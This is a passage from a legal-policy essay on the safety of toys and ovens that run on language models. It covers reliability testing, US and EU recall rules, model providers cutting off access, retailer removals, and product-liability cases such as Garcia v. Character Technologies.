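Long conversations make the problem worse because each reply depends on what came before. A bear that is reliable in its first minute may be unreliable after an hour. Exchanges within a conversation are also not independent tests, so the tester has to count whole conversations. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 hour-long conversations takes 3,000 such conversations, or 125 days of continuous talk. If each of the 50,000 bears had one hour-long conversation a week, that rate would still mean 50 failed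 conversations a week.

When the model is replaced, a brand has to restart its test count, because the old model's passing results are weak evidence about the new one. With three months' notice that the old model will be retired, the brand would have to test about 33,000 exchanges a day to reach three million in time. If it found a failure and changed the model's instructions to fix it, it would have to start again.

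### Fixed models, retesting and monitoring

The simplest remedy is to keep the model the same. Some providers let customers choose a dated version, which prevents sudden upgrades but not retirement or small configuration changes. A brand gets more stability by running a downloadable model on its own server, where nobody else can replace it. The brand then has to maintain the model itself and deal with any flaws that researchers discover later.

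If the model has to change, the law could require retesting. US regulators would first need a rule about conversation, because a change counts as material only if it could affect compliance with an existing rule. In the EU, the new duty to update a toy's safety assessment already provides a basis for retesting. Changes to the written instructions, filters and temperature setting should also require retesting, since a careless edit to any of them could make the earlier test results unreliable. A brand could run a fixed set of questions after every change, as OpenAI already advises developers to do when they switch models. It would also need to add new questions, because a toy might do well only on the old ones.

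Continuous monitoring solves the problem of laboratory tests covering too few exchanges. In the example above, 50,000 bears produce three million exchanges in three days, more than most laboratories would ever run. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027.

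If one reply in a million is dangerous and a brand's monitoring software wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the brand's staff will receive about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. To check the alarms, they will have to read children's private conversations. Brands that delete transcripts quickly to protect privacy will have fewer transcripts to check.

Engineers can also add a second safeguard. If an oven's language model wrongly turns on the heat once in 1,000 commands, and an independent cut-off fails once in 10,000, both should fail together once in ten million. A laboratory can check the two separately with 3,000 and 30,000 tests without a failure, whereas testing the combined system to the same standard would take 30 million.

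The bear has no safeguard as good as a cut-off. A second language model can check the first, but both may well fail on the same questions, so multiplying their failure rates would probably understate how often both fail. It is more dependable to keep some subjects away from the model altogether. If the software recognises a question about matches, it can play a recorded sentence telling the child to ask a grown-up. The laboratory can check that recording once, and then only has to test how often the software fails to recognise such questions.

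## Recalls, withdrawals and cutting off the model

Testing before sale will not catch every fault in a product whose replies vary, so safety law also governs what a company does when it learns of one. In the United States and the EU, the company must tell the authorities, who can force it to act. A model provider can act much faster by cutting off the product's access to the model, but it does so as a private company enforcing its own terms.

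### What a US company must report

Suppose a customer tells an appliance brand that her oven started heating while her family was discussing dinner and melted a plastic tray inside. The brand must report to the CPSC if it has information reasonably suggesting that the oven breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It must do so within 24 hours of obtaining the information, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*. A company that is "truly uncertain" may first investigate for a reasonable time, which the agency's regulations normally limit to ten working days.

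Importers, distributors and retailers have the same duty to report to the CPSC, unless they know that it already has adequate information. A model provider has this duty only if a hosted model counts as a component part, which is doubtful. A provider that supplies twenty toy brands could therefore notice a pattern of dangerous replies before any of the brands did, yet have no duty to report it.

A brand that fixes a hazard by correcting the instructions on its server would still have to report it, because the duty depends on what the company has learned and not on whether the hazard continues.

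The bear's brand would take a risk by not reporting the advice about matches. The CPSC says it does not regulate what toys say, but a later Commission could take a broader view of injury and ask why the company did not report it. A company can report without admitting a defect, and CPSC guidance says that many reports require no corrective action.

### From a hazard finding to a recall

The CPSC can order a recall under the CPSA only if it finds a substantial product hazard. The statute, as published by Justia, defines this as a breach of a safety rule, or a product defect, that creates "a substantial risk of injury to the public". For a defect, the relevant factors include the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products and the severity of the risk. These factors can conflict when a product runs on a hosted model. If an oven's model misreads one command in 1,000, the pattern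 is weak, but every oven sold is defective because they all share the model. Under the agency's regulations, even one defective product can be enough if the possible injury is serious, so a risk of house fires makes a much stronger case for a recall than a risk of melted trays.

Most recalls involve no formal finding, because the company negotiates a voluntary recall with the CPSC's staff. Under the agency's Fast Track programme, the staff make no preliminary finding of a hazard if the company can start the recall within 20 working days. The company avoids an official statement that an injured customer might later quote in court. Federal law still prohibits anyone from selling a product that a company has voluntarily recalled in consultation with the CPSC.

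If the brand refuses, the commissioners can issue a complaint and hold a hearing. They can then order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to stop distributing the product and notify buyers (GovInfo). They can also order repairs, replacements or refunds, whichever they consider in the public interest (CustomsMobile). A company may reduce the refund if the buyer has had the product for a year or more.

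The Federal Hazardous Substances Act has a separate recall power for toys with defects that create a substantial risk of injury to children. Under that power, also reproduced by CustomsMobile, the company chooses the remedy. The bear's brand would probably choose repair, because changing its server costs almost nothing. Under the CPSA, the Commission could insist on refunds. Lexaris's copy of a CPSC regulation still describes the company as choosing the remedy under the CPSA too, but Congress gave that choice to the Commission in 2008.

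Compulsory recalls are slow. The CPSC's case against Amazon took three and a half years from the complaint to the final order. A toy brand might change language models several times in that period and would then argue that the defect no longer exists.

The CPSC can sue directly in federal court over an imminently hazardous product, which the statute on govinfo defines as one presenting an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The court can order a recall, a public warning or refunds. In July 2026, CPSC (2026) announced its first such suit in nearly 40 years, over Lakkzoom immersion water heaters. The Justice Department wants two Chinese companies to be made to recall the heaters, which can burst into flames "within minutes", according to CBS News' *DOJ sues 2 Chinese companies over immersion water heaters* (2026). An oven that often turned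 itself on might meet the same test, but the bear's speech would not under the CPSC's current policy.

### Secrecy, penalties and the number of commissioners

Parents may not hear about an investigation while it is going on. Before the CPSC publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it normally has to take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair, and give the company 15 days to comment. Stricter rules cover what companies themselves report to the CPSC, which must keep those reports confidential unless it has issued a complaint, accepted a written settlement, obtained the company's consent or published a finding that public safety requires disclosure.

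These limits do not apply to consumer groups, which is partly why the public learned about Kumma from PIRG. Parents can also report a dangerous product on SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public database.

The CPSC can warn the public about a product when its maker will not recall it, but it has to justify the warning. In September 2026 a federal judge sent the agency's warning against weighted blankets and swaddles for infants back to it because it had not adequately explained its position, according to Law360's *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets*. A warning about what a toy bear says would need a fuller explanation, since the agency would have to reverse its view of its own powers.

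A company that knowingly fails to report faces civil penalties of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, under limits set in 2022. In 2026, according to CPSC, the treadmill company Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million, close to the maximum, for failing to report a fall hazard immediately. Individuals can also go to prison. In 2023 a federal jury convicted two executives of the appliance company Gree USA for failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire.

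The commissioners have to vote on complaints and recall orders. They have had a quorum again since September, with three of the five seats filled. A quorum is normally three commissioners, but it drops to two when vacancies leave only three in office.

Those commissioners now need the president's approval to keep their jobs. In June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and in September an appeals court upheld his removal of three Democratic CPSC commissioners. A judge closed their case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). A president who wanted the agency to act on chatbots, or to leave them alone, could replace commissioners who disagreed.

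### Whether a marketplace can be made to recall a toy

Many AI toys come from small overseas companies that a US agency would struggle to reach. The CPSC therefore has a strong reason to treat the marketplace as a distributor, because it can order distributors to carry out a recall.

In July 2024 the Commission decided unanimously that Amazon was a distributor of certain goods in its Fulfilled by Amazon program, which stores and delivers products for other sellers. The case concerned more than 400,000 products, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

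The dispute is over whether Amazon qualifies for an exemption for third-party logistics providers, companies that only store or transport goods they do not own. In its federal court complaint, Amazon (2025) objected that the Commission was using a case against one company to expand its powers, and quoted a former acting chairman as saying that the statute was "not perfectly clear". The Commission had argued that Amazon does far more than logistics, citing its role in pricing, payment, customer service and returns in a passage quoted by Consumer Reports. The Commission has the better argument, because the exemption covers companies that "solely" handle goods.

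On 24 November 2026 the federal district court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's challenge, the agency announced. Amazon told Dow Jones that it was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). It has until late January to appeal. Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026), which reposts a Bloomberg Law item, says the order is sealed, but the CPSC's announcement links to a copy.

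If the ruling stands, Amazon would probably count as a distributor of a talking bear that it stores and ships, and so have its own duty to report hazards. The ruling is much less useful against a marketplace that only lists the bear while the seller mails it from Shenzhen.

### Accident reports and recalls in the EU

The GPSR's rules on accidents, alerts, marketplaces and recall remedies apply to the bear and the oven, but its detailed duties for manufacturers do not. If an accident involving a product kills someone or seriously affects their health or safety, the manufacturer must notify the authorities in the country where it happened without undue delay, through the online Safety Business Gateway. Importers and distributors that learn of such an accident must tell the manufacturer. Toy law also requires the bear's brand to inform the authorities immediately if the bear presents a risk,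 even if nobody has been hurt.

An authority that finds a toy dangerous first asks the responsible company to correct it. If the company does not, the authority can order a withdrawal, which stops shops from selling the toy, or a recall, which is meant to get it back from families. Under the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, the authority then tells the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must act too.

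When a product poses a serious risk, authorities share their measures through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. It had 4,127 alerts in 2024, then a record, and 15% of them were for toys, according to *Ecodesign*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The public version of an alert usually shows the product's brand, model and photograph, so parents in the EU can learn about a dangerous toy at a stage when parents in the US might not.

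The consumer also has more say than in the United States. In a recall, the company must let the consumer choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, unless only one is possible or the others would be disproportionate. If a repair takes too long or causes significant inconvenience, the consumer can demand a refund. The company must contact every buyer it can identify, and the notice may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

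These remedies apply only if there is a recall, which the GPSR defines as a measure to get a product returned. Read literally, that does not include a correction made on the bear's server. A brand could therefore make the bear safe overnight without offering anyone a refund. This is reasonable if the correction works, but unfair if it leaves the bear barely able to talk.

In the EU, online marketplaces must register with Safety Gate and name a contact point, as CMS explains. They have two working days to obey an authority's order to remove a dangerous product, and three to deal with a safety complaint from anyone else. If the product is recalled, they must also tell the customers who bought it through them. These duties apply whether or not the marketplace is a distributor, so the EU avoids the question that the CPSC and Amazon disputed for five years.

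### An alarm, a doll and a watch

Regulators had acted against faulty software and listening toys well before toys used language models. In May 2014 the CPSC announced that Nest Labs was recalling about 440,000 Nest Protect smoke alarms. A feature that let owners silence the alarm with a wave could activate by accident and delay a warning, although nobody had reported an injury. Nest disabled the feature through an automatic update, which the CPSC counted as a repair.

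The case shows that the CPSC accepts software as the source of a hazard and an update as the remedy. It is also awkward for the agency's current position on speech, because a smoke alarm, like the bear, only makes sounds, and the fire that injures someone comes from elsewhere. The CPSC could reply that an alarm's silence is a failure of its physical operation, whereas a bear that explains how to light a match is working normally. That distinction is harder to defend if the brand designed the bear to avoid the subject.

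Nest's update reached only the alarms that were online. A company that sells a talking toy bear would not have this problem, because the bear cannot talk without a connection.

In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, banned the doll My Friend Cayla as a concealed surveillance device, not under safety law, because a stranger nearby could connect to it by Bluetooth and listen to a child. The law prohibited even owning such a device, so the agency told parents to destroy the doll, though it did not plan to prosecute them. The ban gave parents no refund. It is a good precedent for acting against toys that record secretly, but a weak one when a toy listens openly and gives dangerous advice.

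The Safe-KID-One, a children's watch from the German company Enox, is closer to the bear because its fault was partly on a server. In 2019 Iceland issued an EU alert ordering a recall. The watch's app sent data without encryption and the server did not check who was requesting it, so a stranger could find a child's location or make the watch call a number of their choice. Authorities treated this as a serious risk under the Radio Equipment Directive, although no part of the watch could injure anyone. The alert does not extend to psychological harm alone, since a stranger who can locate a child is also a physical danger.

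### The provider's power to cut off access

A model provider can disable the speech of every talking bear a brand has sold by blocking one account. By contrast, the CPSC reported at a 2017 workshop that consumers had responded to recalls for only about 6% of the affected products they owned. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which makes the Kumma bear, parents did not have to do anything for the suspension to take effect.

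Cutting off the model is fast, but no safety authority decided whether OpenAI's suspension was necessary, too narrow or too broad. A provider that cuts off a brand also cuts off the brand's harmless products. The provider does not have to tell families why the bear stopped talking or refund the $99 they paid for it. A brand that thinks the decision was wrong can rely only on its contract.

The brand can also connect the bears to another provider's model, perhaps a less careful one, and the families would notice only that the bears had started talking again. Switching off the brand's own server would be more effective, because every conversation has to pass through it whichever model is in use.

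Abruptly cutting off an oven's model could itself be dangerous. If the model becomes unavailable while the oven is hot, saying "turn it off" may do nothing, and an owner who is used to speaking to the oven might walk away while it is still on. The oven needs a timer and physical controls that work without the model.

No US safety authority has clear power to order a model provider to cut off a brand. The CPSC can only give orders to manufacturers, distributors and retailers, so it would have to order the brand to stop using the model or to turn off its own server. A federal court could go slightly further in an imminent-hazard case, because an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant break it. A provider that knowingly kept supplying the model after a court had ordered the brand to stop its toys from talking would therefore risk breaching the injunction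 too.

EU authorities can likewise order the brand to remove the danger. As a last resort, the Market Surveillance Regulation also lets them restrict access to an "online interface", including by asking a third party to do it. The term covers software that is run by or for a company and gives users access to its products. That definition fits a web shop and might cover the bear's app, but it does not easily fit a model that thousands of unrelated customers use.

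Under the AI Act, recalling an AI system can include "disabling the use" of it, which fits cutting off a product's access to its model. However, the definition refers to systems supplied to deployers, a term that excludes families using a product at home. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this power is meant for breaches by the model's provider and for risks on a European scale, and withdrawing a model from the whole EU because of one toy would be disproportionate.

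The clearest precedent for an official order cutting off a model comes from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. A similar order could stop a provider from unlawfully processing children's conversations with a talking toy, but it would not help if the toy gave dangerous advice while complying with privacy law.

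The lack of a direct power matters most when the brand is overseas and ignores the authorities, because the model provider may then be the only company they can reach that can stop the bear from talking.

### Shops act before the regulators

In late 2026, retailers did more than any safety regulator to reduce sales of AI toys in the United States. Walmart and Macy's acted in mid-November, about two weeks before Amazon, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). Walmart and Target pulled the plush cat that described sexual violence to testers, according to an NBC News story linked by Tangermann. Amazon's wider removals became public on 2 December, nine days after a coalition of children's groups asked it and eBay to stop selling AI toys.

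Wingfield (2026), in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*, writes that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have stopped selling new AI toys for children. Walmart described a narrower policy to Newsweek, saying that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that do not meet its certification requirements. This would still allow toys that meet them.

Amazon removed toys from eight brands, including Miko, Curio, Alilo and Contixo, according to a Fairplay count reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). The removals do not closely match the test results. Alilo's bunny had given sexually explicit answers two years running, but PIRG had noted improvements in the Miko 3. Amazon still sells AI companions marketed to adults, and Fairplay's Rachel Franz said that a few children's toys had "slipped through the cracks". She also said that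 eBay had not done the same as Amazon.

A shop's decision to stop selling a toy is not a recall. Families who already own the toy get no notice or refund as a result, and the toy still works. Other shops can keep selling it, because the federal ban on selling recalled products does not apply to a toy that a retailer has simply dropped.

Brands now need Amazon's approval to return to the site. They must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, get parental consent where required and let parents control their child's activity and data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*. Amazon can enforce these conditions on every seller at once, without a hearing or a dispute about what counts as an injury. But "suitable for children" could require anything from a week of adversarial testing to a completed form, and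 Franz told Giella that it was unclear how the approvals would work. Unless Amazon requires a new approval when the model changes, a brand could pass the check in December with a safer model and switch to a cheaper one in January.

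## Who can be held liable in US courts

Recalling a toy or taking it off sale does not compensate a child it has already hurt. Her family has to claim compensation from a company, usually under one state's product liability law. Congress has never passed a general product liability statute, although a pending bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. State courts made most of this law. They often borrow from the Restatements, which are summaries of US law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement is not binding in a state until its courts adopt it.

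A family can usually bring several claims at once. Under strict liability, a company is liable for injuries caused by its defective product even if it was careful. To prove negligence, the family has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A warranty claim depends on what the seller promised, such as "safe for ages 3 and up" on the box.

### From the factory to the shop

In most states, strict liability covers every business that sells a defective product, from the manufacturer to the retailer. If a talking bear injures a child, the family can sue the Shenzhen factory, the California importer, the Ohio brand and the toy shop without first working out which of them made the mistake. A brand that sells another company's bear as its own is liable as if it had made the bear.

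Shops have more protection because many states exempt sellers that only passed on a sealed box, though often not when a family would otherwise have nobody to sue. Under Ohio's statute, for example, a shop takes on the manufacturer's liability if the manufacturer cannot be sued in Ohio or cannot pay, or if the shop sold the product under its own label.

States disagree about whether an online marketplace is liable for defective products that other companies sell on it. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company had sold through Amazon's storage and delivery program. A year later the Texas Supreme Court ruled for Amazon in the case of a toddler who had swallowed a battery from a remote control, because Amazon had never owned the remote. Ohio's highest court had also ruled for Amazon, in a case where the seller shipped the goods itself.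 A family could therefore have a claim against Amazon over a toy bear bought on its website in California but not in Texas.

### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

A teddy bear that runs on a language model is plainly a product. If a child were hurt because of something it said, the company that sells it would argue that the bear's physical parts were not defective and that the harm came from the ideas it expressed.

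The leading case for that argument is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product, even though the paper and binding are. It also refused to make publishers check the accuracy of what they print, since the cost could discourage them from publishing.

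The same court had treated aeronautical charts differently. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner had crashed near Las Vegas. The approach chart showed the area from above and from the side, in two drawings that appeared to use the same scale but did not. The court agreed that the chart was a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it went further and held a chart publisher liable for faithfully reproducing a faulty landing procedure that the government had designed. The judges in *Winter* left these rulings in place, comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom encyclopedia to a book about how to use one.

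The oven's statements can fall on either side of this line. If its voice assistant says that the oven is off while it is still heating, the owner relies on the assistant as an instrument, much as a pilot relies on a chart. If the assistant says that pink chicken is safe to eat, its advice is closer to the mushroom book. If the model turns on the heat by mistake, the argument does not apply, because no idea is involved.

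The bear's directions for lighting a match also resemble the mushroom book, but imperfectly. A publisher prints a fixed text that an author wrote and an adult can inspect, whereas the bear's brand sells a machine that composes an answer for a particular five-year-old, and the brand chose the model, the written instructions and the filter. *Brocklesby* also suggests that the brand could not escape liability by blaming the model provider for the words, if a court regards the bear as more like a chart than a book.

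### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far on harm from a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a role-play app, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked to the app's characters for ten months. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, their former employer.

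In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so she decided only which claims Garcia could try to prove.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Judge Conway separated the app's content from its design. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. But she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design choices and not from the ideas expressed in it. The conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but in Conway's view the alleged design defects had made them possible.

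That reasoning helps the family of a child who is burned after talking to the bear. They would sue over the decision to put a model for adults into a toy for small children, the lack of a working filter, or a memory long enough to let conversations drift, rather than over the sentence about matches. A brand could fairly object that the same reasoning would make a publisher liable for a bad mushroom book because it chose not to hire a mycologist, and *Winter* protects the publisher. The distinction between design and content is most convincing when the missing feature has nothing to do with any particular message, as with an age check or an alert to parents.

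The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output. Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had compared it with video games and social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The company could raise the argument again with more evidence.

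The judge also held that the company owed its users a duty of care, because it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. The claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices went ahead, but Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress did not.

No jury heard the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that they had also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a wider move by courts to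 examine how software is designed, which began with social media. Other judges can follow the ruling but do not have to, and the settlement ended any chance that an appeals court would review it.

### When the supplier of a part is liable

Google did not run Character.AI, so Garcia relied partly on the component-parts rule in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under that rule, a component's supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

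The company that designs the finished product is generally responsible for choosing suitable parts. If a screw manufacturer had to check each customer's design, it would need experts in everything from cots to aircraft.

The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reports that a Google spokesperson denied that the company had made or run the app, or any "component part" of it. But the companies had unusually close ties. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* recounts that Google later licensed Character.AI's technology, rehired key engineers and provided its cloud computing. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Judge Conway found these allegations sufficient for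 the component claim to proceed. She added that it would not have been enough for the app merely to use similar technology that Google had made public.

A provider that sells the bear's brand the same API access it sells everyone else is in a much stronger position than Google was. It took no part in designing the bear, so the family would have to show that the model itself was defective. That would be hard to show, because a model that tells an adult how to light a match is doing what most of its users want. PIRG found OpenAI models giving sexual answers in toys from two unrelated brands, which suggests the models were a poor choice for toys. But a component can be unsuitable for one use without being defective. The family's case would be stronger if the provider had sold a filter specifically to protect children and it had failed.

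The closest precedent for suing a model provider is the litigation over Teflon jaw implants. In the 1980s the Texas company Vitek made the implants with DuPont's Teflon, and they broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996, because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and Vitek had designed the implant. A model provider would make the same argument about a general-purpose model. The argument is weaker for a provider that generates every reply as the toy is used and can cut off the toy's access, since DuPont had no control over Teflon it had already sold.

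A provider that advises the brand takes on more risk. The Restatement's commentary says that technical advice about a component is not substantial participation by itself, so a help desk that explains the temperature setting should not count. Helping to design a component specifically for the finished product can count. Even joint design may not be enough, since Judge Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat manufacturer that had designed seats with Saturn and still escaped liability. But if the provider's engineers train a special version of the model for the bear and write its instructions, they are taking part in the design of the toy. The awkward result is that a provider that helps a brand make its toy safer is more exposed to liability than one that asks only for payment details.

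A company that sells another's product as its own can be liable as the manufacturer. Under the Restatement, a company that only licenses its logo does not take on this liability, but one that also participates substantially in the product's design, manufacture or distribution does. For a co-branded toy from a partnership like the one between Mattel and OpenAI, the model provider's liability would therefore depend mainly on what its staff did to help design, make or distribute the toy.

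Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Routine services open to everyone do not count. The judge let the claim proceed because Google allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI and knew from its own research that the underlying model was dangerous. An ordinary API account looks more like a routine service, but a provider can no longer claim ignorance once a consumer group has sent it transcripts from a particular toy.

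### The chatbot cases since Garcia

There appears to be no reported US lawsuit over what a toy running on a language model told a child, but lawsuits over chatbots on phones and computers are increasing. OpenAI faced 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on a single day in October.

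The nearest parallel to the bear is a lawsuit over a school laptop. A North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version of its Gemini model on school-issued Chromebooks, and that the model coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. As with the bear, an adult institution gave a child a device with a model in it. But Google supplies both the model and the laptop's operating system, so the case may be little help in judging the liability of a provider that has never seen the device.

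OpenAI's defence in another suit shows what a model provider might argue about the bear. A woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. The argument suits a chatbot with hundreds of millions of adult users better than a toy, because the bear's brand knows that its users are between 3 and 8 and that children of that age do what a trusted character suggests.

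OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable reader would have taken ChatGPT's false statements as fact, because of its warnings about errors. The court also gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to reduce such errors, which could help a careful toy brand defend against a negligence claim. The finding about warnings would be almost no help to the brand, because a four-year-old can't read a disclaimer and would still believe the toy if she could.

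In July 2026 another judge declined to settle several new questions in Starbuck's suit against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge thought it was too early to rule out the allegation (Claims Journal, 2026). A family's lawyer should still be wary of relying on the toy bear's explanation of why it mentioned matches, because a language model can produce a fluent but wrong explanation of its own behaviour.

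### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people seldom succeed in suing a social network over another user's post. But the law does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

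The model composed the toy bear's reply, so the model provider seems to be a creator of it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues the opposite, citing cases in which courts protected recommendation tools that treated all content alike. That comparison would work better for a toy that read web pages aloud. Although the language model learned from other people's writing, nobody else wrote the sentence the child heard.

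Recent rulings favour the families. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs sued over fraudulent advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped produce. The court accepted that material the algorithm chose by itself could be "the creation of Meta", a conclusion that Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call unprecedented. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are more broadly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal.

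The brand could argue that the model provider wrote the reply, which would make it someone else's information under Section 230. The provider could likewise attribute the reply to the brand's instructions. Both arguments are flawed because more than one company can be responsible for developing the same sentence. A family can also avoid these arguments by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that Snapchat's speed display had encouraged teenagers to drive at over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing over its own feature and not over anyone's message.

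If a company argues that the First Amendment protects a toy's replies as the company's own speech, it becomes harder to claim that Section 230 also applies, because Section 230 covers only content provided by someone else. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them.

The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle if the bear's words count as speech. In 1981 Georgia's Supreme Court ruled against an 11-year-old who had lost part of his sight after using a pellet and a balloon to copy a sound effect from a Disney television programme. The court thought the programme had not created a clear and present danger, and noted that he was the only one of millions of young viewers to report an injury. A toy brand would cite that case, but the family could answer that the bear was replying to one child's question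 in her bedroom, whereas Disney broadcast the same programme to everybody.

Judges have not agreed on how much a person must contribute before a machine's output counts as speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that algorithms that predict what will interest users are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The ruling helps the families only a little, because an algorithm that selects videos differs from one that writes sentences.

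### Distress, arbitration and distant factories

US courts compensate people for physical injury much more readily than for emotional distress. If a toy burns a child, a court can also award damages for the distress from the burn. If a talking bear begged her not to leave and she slept badly for a week, courts in many states would award her nothing, because they require a physical impact, a physical symptom or a narrow escape from physical danger. Claims for deliberately causing distress are also hard to win. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Conway dismissed a mother's claim because such claims in Florida typically require offensive physical contact, and because the mother was not present when the chatbot talked to her son.

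Lawyers are testing these limits. In December 2026 a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area sued Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a role-play app, over sexually explicit conversations with her nine-year-old daughter. *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (Focal News, 2026) reports that she is seeking damages for emotional distress and relies partly on a new California law on chatbots. A law like this could help a frightened child more than any change in ordinary product law.

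Arbitration clauses can also keep a claim out of court. A parent who sets up the bear's app will probably accept terms that send disputes to a private arbitrator and rule out class actions. Those terms may well bind a parent who wants $99 back, but whether they bind the child depends on the wording and the state. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to send children's claims over recordings by Amazon's Alexa to arbitration, because only their parents had accepted the terms. But Florida's Supreme Court had earlier enforced an arbitration agreement that a mother signed on her son's behalf before a safari on which he was killed. Children can usually cancel contracts they made themselves, and Garcia cancelled her son's on behalf of his estate.

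A family may also have trouble bringing a foreign company into court. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that a worker could not sue an English manufacturer in New Jersey over the machine that injured his hand there, although an American distributor had sold it. A factory in Shenzhen that ships toy bears to a trading company in California could make the same objection to a suit in Ohio. Even a family that wins may struggle to collect, because Chinese courts seldom enforce US judgments. The importer is usually a better defendant, and the largest model providers are American companies that cannot object to jurisdiction in every state.

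### How API contracts move the loss

The brand and the model provider decide between themselves who bears the cost of an injury, and the provider normally writes the contract.

In 2025 Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibited its use in any service "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18". OpenAI's rules require brands to "keep minors safe". If a toy bear that runs on one of these models injures a child, Google can argue that the toy brand broke its contract by using Gemini at all, and OpenAI can argue that the brand broke its contract by failing to keep the child safe.

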